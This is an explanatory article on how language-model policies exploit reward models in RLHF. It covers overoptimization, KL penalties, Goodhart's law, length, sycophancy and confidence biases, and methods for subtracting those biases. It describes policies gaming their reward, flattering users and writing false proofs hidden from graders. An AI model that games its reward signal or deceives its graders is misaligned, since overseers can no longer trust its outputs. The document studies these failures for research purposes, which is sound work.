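# Natural-looking and incoherent exploits of reward models

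## Reward models and the two ways to fool them

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who are slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Developers now use other sources of reward as well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists programs that verify an answer and language models that grade it against a rubric, and uses preference-trained reward models for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the response.

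A reward model's estimate of quality is sometimes wrong, and a policy trained to raise that estimate tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates. A response with a high score and low real quality is an exploit. Some exploits read like ordinary answers but score more than they deserve because they are long, flattering or confident. Others are incoherent strings of tokens (the word fragments language models use to build text) that no ordinary model would write, yet a reward model rates them above good answers. Both kinds result from how reward models learn.

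### Learning from comparisons

The training data consist of comparisons. Each holds a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a labeler preferred and a response y⁻ that the labeler rejected. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number r(x, y), and train it until the numbers reproduce the choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

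P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is close to zero when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and about equal to the margin when it ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls it the most common objective for reward models.

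In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

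The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave every predicted preference the same, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstration answers averaged zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when responses fall into separate clusters, training can get the ranking right inside each cluster and still leave the offset between clusters poorly determined. Incoherent text looks like an extreme case of this. Labelers choose between attempts at an answer and hardly ever see a page of random tokens beside a good reply, so the loss puts almost no constraint on that page's score and the network has to extrapolate.

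Natural-looking exploits arise differently, because labelers do see long, flattering and confident answers and sometimes choose them for bad reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model that fits such choices perfectly learns the mistake. The model may also reward a feature in itself when that feature only correlates with quality in the data. Length is the usual example.

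### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to increase. The gold reward is the measure of quality that the proxy stands in for. It may be human judgement, correctness on problems with a checkable answer, or a larger reward model used in place of human judges. An exploit has high proxy reward and low gold reward, so nobody can recognize one from the proxy reward alone.

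Collecting enough human labels is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a synthetic set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

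The gold model defines quality in these experiments, so they cannot detect misleading answers that labelers approve of only because the answers appear to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Using human judgement as the gold standard would leave much the same problem, since a sufficiently deceptive answer would also raise the measured gold reward.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

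The simplest way to optimize against a reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes n responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The kept responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary output, and researchers measure the shift by the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀ to the new policy π:

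KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. If the new policy always gave one response that the initial policy gives one time in a hundred, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n, the standard formula is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from about 6 nats at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest number of samples that Gao and colleagues tried. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound, though much of the literature had assumed it was exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when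 the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is usually a fair assumption for long answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of the responses that did well and lowers the probability of those that did badly. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO. In the version that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and "well" means better than the group's mean reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

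average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs similar to those that the reward model saw in training.

Best-of-n always samples from the initial policy and so searches close to it, whereas each RL update starts from where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with the curve d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for RL, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. RL needed more KL divergence both to improve gold reward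 and to reduce it, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### What the penalty favours

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it as

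π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the initial policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and the smaller β is, the more violent the reweighting. With no penalty at all the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, whatever that is.

An invented example shows how the outcome depends on β. Suppose that on some prompt the initial policy gives a padded answer with probability 0.01, and the reward model scores it 2. Suppose also that some gibberish string has a log-probability of −1000 and a score of 40. The logarithm of each response's weight in the optimum is its log-probability under the initial policy plus 1/β times its reward, leaving out Z, which is the same for both.

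| β | Padded answer: −4.6 + 2/β | Gibberish: −1000 + 40/β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | −600 |
| 0.0382 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.02 | 95.4 | 1000 |

At β = 0.1 the padded answer is ahead by 615 nats, so the gibberish is negligible, but at β = 0.02 the gibberish is ahead by more than 900. The two tie when β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, 38/995.4, or about 0.038. Because the weights are exponential, a small change in β across that point almost completely replaces one kind of exploit with the other.

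The padded answer can become likely without such a weak penalty. If every other response scores 0, the optimal policy gives it a probability of about 7% at β = 1, up from 1% in the initial policy, and practically 100% at β = 0.1.

Coefficients used in practice are about this size. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports PPO runs with β between 0.01 and 0.05, though the invented tie falls in this range only by coincidence. In a measured case, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token strings that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Their best string had a log-probability of about −1340 under Llama 2-chat, the chat model they used as the initial policy. This made it less probable than the invented gibberish, but its reward was only some two points above the chat model's average. A policy that wrote nothing except that string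 would beat an unchanged policy only at β below about 0.002, so the usual penalties are more than strong enough against it. However, the search ran for 1,000 iterations on one reward model, and a string with a much higher score would raise the threshold in proportion.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average score from the reward model by devoting a tiny fraction of its output to the responses with the largest errors. Its KL divergence stays close to zero, and its gold reward doesn't improve. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, the optimal policy under the penalty does improve gold reward. The scores they sampled from two open reward models looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous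 plot, but they expect the independence assumption to fail in practice.

### What training can reach

The formula for the optimum describes the result of perfect optimization, but RL learns only from responses that the policy has sampled. A log-probability of −1000 is a chance of about one in 10^434, so even a run that samples a billion billion responses will not draw the gibberish. The reward model therefore never scores it, and no update makes it more likely. With β set to zero, the mathematical optimum in the example is gibberish, but an actual run would almost certainly settle on the padded answer, which turns up once in every hundred samples. Best-of-n has the same limit: 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one padded answer, but no feasible number of draws will include the gibberish.

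RL can get around this because the policy it samples from changes during training. A text that is unreachable at the start can become reachable through a chain of intermediate texts, each a little stranger and scoring a little higher than the one before. Whether such a chain exists depends on the particular reward model and can't be determined from the formula. A search that edits tokens directly doesn't need a chain of likely samples, which is how Kwa and colleagues found a string that their chat model would never have written.

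### Three meanings of "distribution"

Papers on reward models often call natural-looking exploits "in-distribution" and gibberish "out-of-distribution". These labels are confusing because the distribution can be the reward model's training data, the initial policy's outputs, or readable language in general.

Responses unlike the reward model's training data and responses the initial policy would rarely produce overlap only partly. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from supervised policies, so the reward model's data resembled the initial policy's outputs, but more than 96% of the dataset was in English. A fluent Welsh answer to a Welsh question may be typical of the initial policy even though the reward model's training data contains almost nothing like it. Stiennon and colleagues included human-written summaries in their comparisons, some of which the policy might hardly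 ever have produced. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead count a response as out-of-distribution when two reward models disagree about it far more than they do about samples from the initial policy. They found responses with no punctuation and responses with random text in the middle, which are odd but not entirely gibberish.

It is clearer to separate how probable a response is under the initial policy from whether a reader would take it for an ordinary attempt at an answer. An exploit is on-distribution if the initial policy already produces it with appreciable probability, and off-distribution if the policy would almost never produce it. This probability is for a kind of response rather than its exact wording, because any particular page of text, however ordinary, has a minute probability.

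| | Looks natural | Does not look natural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable under the initial policy | An answer padded with restatements and caveats | A reply stuck repeating one sentence, from a weak model prone to loops |
| Improbable under the initial policy | A proof with one well-hidden false step | A string of random tokens |

For a well-trained chat model, the top right cell is nearly empty. Most discussion considers only the diagonal, padding and random tokens, as though improbable text were always visibly broken. This leaves out the false proof. An initial policy that cannot prove a theorem will usually fail in some obvious way. A proof with one error, placed where a grader will not look, may be very rare in its output, but it reads like any other proof.

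In the invented example, such a proof might have a log-probability of −30 and a reward of 6. Most of its tokens are ordinary mathematical prose, so it lies far closer to the initial policy than the gibberish does. At β = 0.1 its log-weight is −30 + 60 = 30, higher than the padded answer's 15.4. It outweighs both of the other responses for every β between about 0.035 and 0.16. A penalty strong enough to suppress the gibberish completely can therefore leave the false proof with the highest weight, and a human reviewer looking for nonsense would pass it too. However, a log-probability of −30 is about one chance in ten trillion, so best-of-n with 60,000 samples would almost certainly miss the proof. RL could reach it gradually if slightly better-disguised errors earned slightly higher scores.

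### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, named after economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise that makes the proxy differ from the goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher changes the grades directly. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals causes the relation to collapse.

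Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain overoptimization. If proxy reward is gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward start to fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. This mechanism does not affect ordinary outputs, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, but hard optimization pushes a system beyond them.

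"Extremal" exploits can be readable. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model will go on crediting length past the point where it helps, and the result can be a readable ten-page reply to a simple question. They use "adversarial" Goodhart to mean that a policy actively manipulates its proxy, whereas an adversarial example in machine learning is any input that somebody has constructed to fool a network. They judged their GPT-3-series models too weak for such manipulation and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models were capable of it. A policy that wrote false proofs in order to get past a grader would be an instance of adversarial Goodhart, but one that drifted into writing the same proofs, word for word, only because they had scored well would not.

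## Length, agreement and confidence: what ordinary training exploits

Initial policies already sometimes pad their answers, go along with users' mistakes and state guesses as facts. These are on-distribution exploits, so best-of-n and RL find them without any special search. They are also the best-documented natural-looking exploits.

Researchers measure such a bias by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same, then recording how the score moves. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One is an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network. The other four are recent and score near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether reward models rank good responses above bad ones. Three are from Skywork's second series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The names of these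 four, as used below, give the base model and its size in billions of parameters. A bias in the scores does not guarantee that a policy will exploit it, so evidence from policy training matters separately.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the usual early reference on length, investigates how reward and length correlate in RLHF. Part of the correlation probably comes from the labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that developers instruct annotators to choose the more informative response, and informative responses tend to be longer.

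Fein and colleagues tested for a length bias on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, both with and without the padding. An unbiased model should do equally well in both cases.

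| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model, at 49.5%, does no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on these problems. It appears accurate on the padded answers only because it favors length. The recent models are biased against length. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some penalty for length is reasonable, because few readers want a 477-word answer to a grade-school sum, but it should not rank a wrong answer above a right one.

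Other measurements on the same models give a different sign. Across all the responses in RewardBench 2, the scores of the four recent models correlate positively with length, at between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations pool different prompts, so they also reflect any tendency for prompts with long answers to get high scores. An optimizer, however, compares answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions, the correlation within a prompt ranged from −0.06 to 0.17.

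Those within-prompt correlations are small. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.1 between score and length, that answer would be about a quarter of a standard deviation longer than average. RL can increase length more than best-of-64 selection does.

To estimate how much of a policy's reward gain comes from length, one can sort responses into length bands and measure how much the reward rises within each band. Suppose short answers score 1 on average and long ones 2, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 70%. The mean reward rises by 0.5 even if the average score within each band stays the same. If scores also rise by 0.1 within both bands, the total gain is 0.6, and the shift to longer answers accounts for 83% of it. Some of that 83% may still be real improvement, because longer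 answers are sometimes better.

Policy training gives rougher evidence. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained two small policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model with GRPO, a group-based form of RL. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331, but their quality, which Claude Sonnet 5 graded on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew less, from 301 words to 318, and improved more, from 3.85 to 4.02. For Qwen3-4B, training seems to have mostly added length. The experiment doesn't separate how much of the reward gain came from length and how much from quality, and the grader is another language model that may have its own length bias.

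### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that preference models often give a higher score to a response that agrees with the user than to a correct one.

Fein and colleagues gave reward models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, which rules out deference on questions it couldn't answer. A wrong suggestion made the model rank the user's answer first 24% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 58% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 63% for DeBERTa.

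Giving weight to the user's opinion can also help a reward model find the right answer. On maths questions that AllenAI-Llama-8B had got wrong, it ranked the right answer first 96% of the time when the user suggested it. People who state an answer are often correct, so a reward model that favours their answer will do well on ordinary data. This also makes it hard to tell how far raters share the bias. Li and colleagues list sycophantic phrasing among the features that correlate strongly with annotators' choices but are not part of quality, but that correlation would also arise if users were usually right.

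The effect was small in the policies that Liu and colleagues trained. The grader's sycophancy score rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither experiment covers every form of sycophancy, since a model can praise a bad poem or endorse a selfish decision without getting any multiple-choice question wrong.

### Confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, measured the confidence bias by appending confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and seeing which ratings the reward models scored highest. Fein and colleagues used a similar test and a simpler one, in which they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a sound reward model that knows the subject should give

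r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

A hedge should therefore slightly lower a correct answer's score and raise an incorrect one's. In practice it usually lowered both. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge only 0.7% of the time, and it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Across four datasets and five reward models, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. There were exceptions, such as AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the wrong answer higher with the hedge 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

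The preference for a plain statement hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 98.6% when it had not. Labelers might well share this preference, because a hedged answer is less useful to someone who already trusts the source. Labelers who can't check an answer can also judge little beyond how it sounds. But only reward models scored the matched pairs, so the results can't show whether people would have chosen differently.

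A policy does not always learn even a bias this strong. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, the same reward model that scored nearly every plain statement above its hedged version. After 600 steps, the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions were still at their initial levels, so higher stated confidence explains little or none of the reward gain in that run. The policy may have hedged too rarely for the bias to matter, or other changes may have raised the reward more easily.

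### Reward models that penalize all three

Some recent reward models seem to penalize these features. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared matched pairs on two open models: an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters and ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 objectives. The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, and a positive value means the model rewards the suspect feature.

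| Feature | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

The Skywork model penalizes length, agreement and confidence, while ArmoRM rewards confidence. But the built-in probes use only two or three pairs, far too few to estimate a standard deviation. This makes the effect size d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, unreliable. Differences of 1.0 and 1.2 points would give a d of about 7.8, while differences of 0.5 and 1.7, with the same mean, would give 1.3. Nadaf describes the probes as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends larger custom sets.

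A second experiment in the same work suggests the opposite. Nadaf extracted a direction for "agreement" from the Skywork model's internal activations and added it to the activations for other responses. The reward rose by about one point per unit added. Directions for confidence and for hedging also raised the reward, although the two are near opposites, which suggests that the directions contain something besides the concepts they are named after. The tests by Fein and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they covered more than 27,000 questions, and they found a large penalty for hedging in Skywork's later models. The curated training data do seem to have reversed the length bias, as the GSM8K results independently show.

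### Subtracting a bias

If a reward model represents a feature such as length as a direction in its activations, developers can subtract that direction without retraining. Fein and colleagues took h, the final vector of activations from which the model computes its score. They averaged h over long answers and over short answers, and scaled the difference between the two averages to a unit vector p. They then replaced h with

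h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along p. When the score is a linear function w · h + b, the edit changes it by −α (p · h)(w · p), so it has no effect unless the reward weights w have a component along the bias direction p.

After the edit, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the padded correct answer on 75.5% of the maths problems, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy with short answers barely changed. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about what we would expect from a model that cannot identify the correct answer. The edit also reduced the average accuracy lost by hedging a correct answer to almost nothing, and the scores began to reflect whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 34% when it had not.

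For sycophancy, the same method mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. The table gives the figures before and after the edit on two of the four datasets. BigBench is a mixed collection of reasoning tasks.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion, GSM8K | Follows a wrong suggestion, BigBench | Follows a right suggestion, GSM8K | Follows a right suggestion, BigBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
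| DeBERTa | 86.9 → 78.5% | 68.7 → 64.6% | 61.1 → 24.6% | 41.2 → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 → 42.2% | 54.5 → 30.2% | 69.1 → 24.7% | 65.9 → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 → 22.3% | 36.5 → 16.0% | 35.3 → 26.9% | 57.0 → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 → 88.7% | 55.4 → 52.4% | 96.3 → 27.6% | 78.0 → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 17.7% | 50.2 → 29.0% | 35.9 → 16.0% |

The reward model gets wrong suggestions on questions it had answered correctly without help, and right suggestions on questions it had answered wrongly. On GSM8K, AllenAI-Llama-8B did worse with both kinds after the edit. It followed wrong suggestions more often, and right ones only about as often as if it had guessed among four options. On MMLU, two other models also followed wrong suggestions slightly more often, but the increases were not statistically significant.

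Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on a reward model's activations to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for telling long answers from short ones. If both kinds of agreement share much the same direction, subtracting that direction removes the useful kind along with the harmful kind.

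The edit can also remove useful information about confidence. In the test with confidence labels, the researchers appended "low", "medium" or "high" and correlated the highest-scoring label with whether the reward model got the question right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full-strength removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the best correlation before the edit, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

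Removing the length direction had a modest effect on which answers the reward models selected. When they chose the best of 64 answers to GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the four recent models. With general instructions, four of the five edited models selected better answers than their unedited versions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B selected worse ones.

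Liu and colleagues edit the reward weights w instead of the activations h. For a linear score this is the same operation, since subtracting a direction from w has the same effect as subtracting it from h. They estimate the direction differently, choose a strength for each feature, and select which of several features to correct on each new dataset. They tested five other reward models on pairs of chatbot answers, drawn from human votes, in which style conflicts with the better choice. The edit raised the models' average agreement with the preferred choice from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the rate expected from random guessing. Policies trained against the edited reward gave shorter and less sycophantic responses than those trained against the original one. Response quality was higher for Qwen3-4B (4.53 against 4.29) and practically the same for Llama-3.2-3B.

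Li and colleagues intervene earlier, while the reward model is being fitted. They train a second small network to predict a feature, such as which response in a pair is longer, from the reward model's activations. They also add a penalty to the reward model's loss for any information that makes this prediction possible. Unlike a linear correction, this method can account for a curved relationship, such as reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls. The developer must still name the feature in advance and decide how much of its influence is unwanted.

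### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that such corrections can transfer the problem from one feature to another, and call this reward bias substitution. In the training run in which stated confidence did not move, the reward was the reward model's own score. They repeated the run with a length penalty, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds at each setting. As λ went from 0 to 8:

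- the mean length of a response fell from 204 tokens to 170
- mean stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%
- accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions stayed the same

Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed in the initial policy's answers, each with a variance of 1, and that their covariance is s. Let the reward be a × length + b × confidence. Reweighting the initial policy by the exponential of the reward, as in the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, then shifts the two averages by

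length: (a + s·b)/β  confidence: (b + s·a)/β

Hedging takes words, so confident answers are probably shorter and s is probably negative. If s = −0.4 and β, a and b all equal 1, confidence rises by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the developer removes the reward for length (a = 0), confidence rises by 1.0, and if the developer penalizes length (a = −1), it rises by 1.4. The reward for confidence, b, is the same in all three cases. Confidence rises more after the correction because longer answers contain more hedges, so the reward for length had been limiting the increase.

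If s were +0.4 instead, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.4 to 1.0. The side effect therefore depends on how features occur together in the policy's own answers, and a benchmark made from other models' answers doesn't contain that information. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four initial policies for which correcting the same reward model gives identical benchmark results, even if the benchmark records the true quality of every response. After optimization, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one suffers substitution, and one gets worse because the correction removed something useful. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

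Length and endorsement are correlated in real answers. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement, although the GRPO runs showed no significant change in sycophancy.

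The term "substitution" overstates what the training experiment shows. Lamparth and colleagues use it whenever another unwanted feature moves and true quality fails to improve, whether or not one caused the other. A rise of 0.04 in stated confidence is unlikely to have caused a 15-point fall in accuracy. The penalty may instead have removed working that helped the policy recall facts, which would also fit the unchanged results on multiple-choice questions.

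A published length correction shows more directly how a benchmark can hide a failure. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu et al., 2025) estimates how reward varies with length over a whole dataset and subtracts the trend. In a re-evaluation with general instructions, this cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from +0.09 to −0.23. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

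Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on correcting preference biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend optimizing at least two different initial policies against the corrected reward and measuring changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. This test is practical for maths and factual questions, but for open-ended writing it requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers already lacked. A bias that nobody thought to measure can also still grow. Liu and colleagues partly meet the standard. They trained two policies and tracked quality, verbosity and sycophancy, but did not report the policies' confidence.

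### Errors from raters and errors from the model

A reward model's error has two parts. Let q be the true quality of a response, h the score that would reproduce the labelers' choices exactly, and r the score the model gives. Then

r − q = (h − q) + (r − h)

The first part is the raters' mistake, which the model has learned correctly. The second is the model's error in matching the raters. Collecting more labels from the same people brings r closer to h but doesn't bring h closer to q.

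Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favour of the longer answer. With 100 such pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.20, so a reward model might by luck have almost no length bias. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.02, and the model will reliably have the bias. More labels of the same kind only make the estimate more precise, but the 60% itself could change if labelers were better trained or better paid, or had more time or tools for checking facts.

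Replacing the labelers with a language model doesn't avoid this. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward model then inherits the language model's biases. Comparing several reward models to see where they disagree also won't expose a bias they all learned from the same labels.

More labels do not correct all of the reward model's own errors. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons, however large the set. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, no one can tell from even a million pairs whether the labelers wanted quality or length. More labels help only if some of the sampled pairs contain a shorter, better answer and a longer, worse one. When such pairs are rare, developers have to create them deliberately rather than just collect more labels.

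Some of the error seems to come from the reward models themselves. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models, and they follow wrong suggestions 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Shared labels alone cannot explain that spread, although each figure comes from a somewhat different set of questions, because the test keeps only those that the model can answer. The models are also biased towards answers in particular positions. On multiple-choice GSM8K, Fein and colleagues found that accuracy varied with whether the correct option was A, B, C or D, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and about 8 for the two larger Skywork models. Labelers are an unlikely source of this bias, since reward models rarely see multiple-choice questions in training.

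Separating the two parts properly would require showing the same matched pairs to the labelers and comparing their choices with the reward model's scores. Without that comparison, correction methods can preserve the labelers' mistakes. Liu and colleagues, for instance, limit the strength of each edit so that the reward model loses little accuracy on held-out preference pairs. If the labels on those pairs also favoured confident answers, an edit that removed the bias would lower the measured accuracy, and the limit would restrict it.

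## Ordinary training runs that ended in degenerate output

Padded, flattering and overconfident answers pass as ordinary ones. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, write that the high-scoring inputs in this earlier work "still look like reasonable text". But in some training runs, policies have ended up writing plainly bad output although nobody had trained them to fool a reward model, so developers need to worry about nonsense even without a deliberate attack.

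### Overoptimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They ran PPO against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with a range of KL penalties to find out how far they could optimize against it. Labelers compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less even as the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

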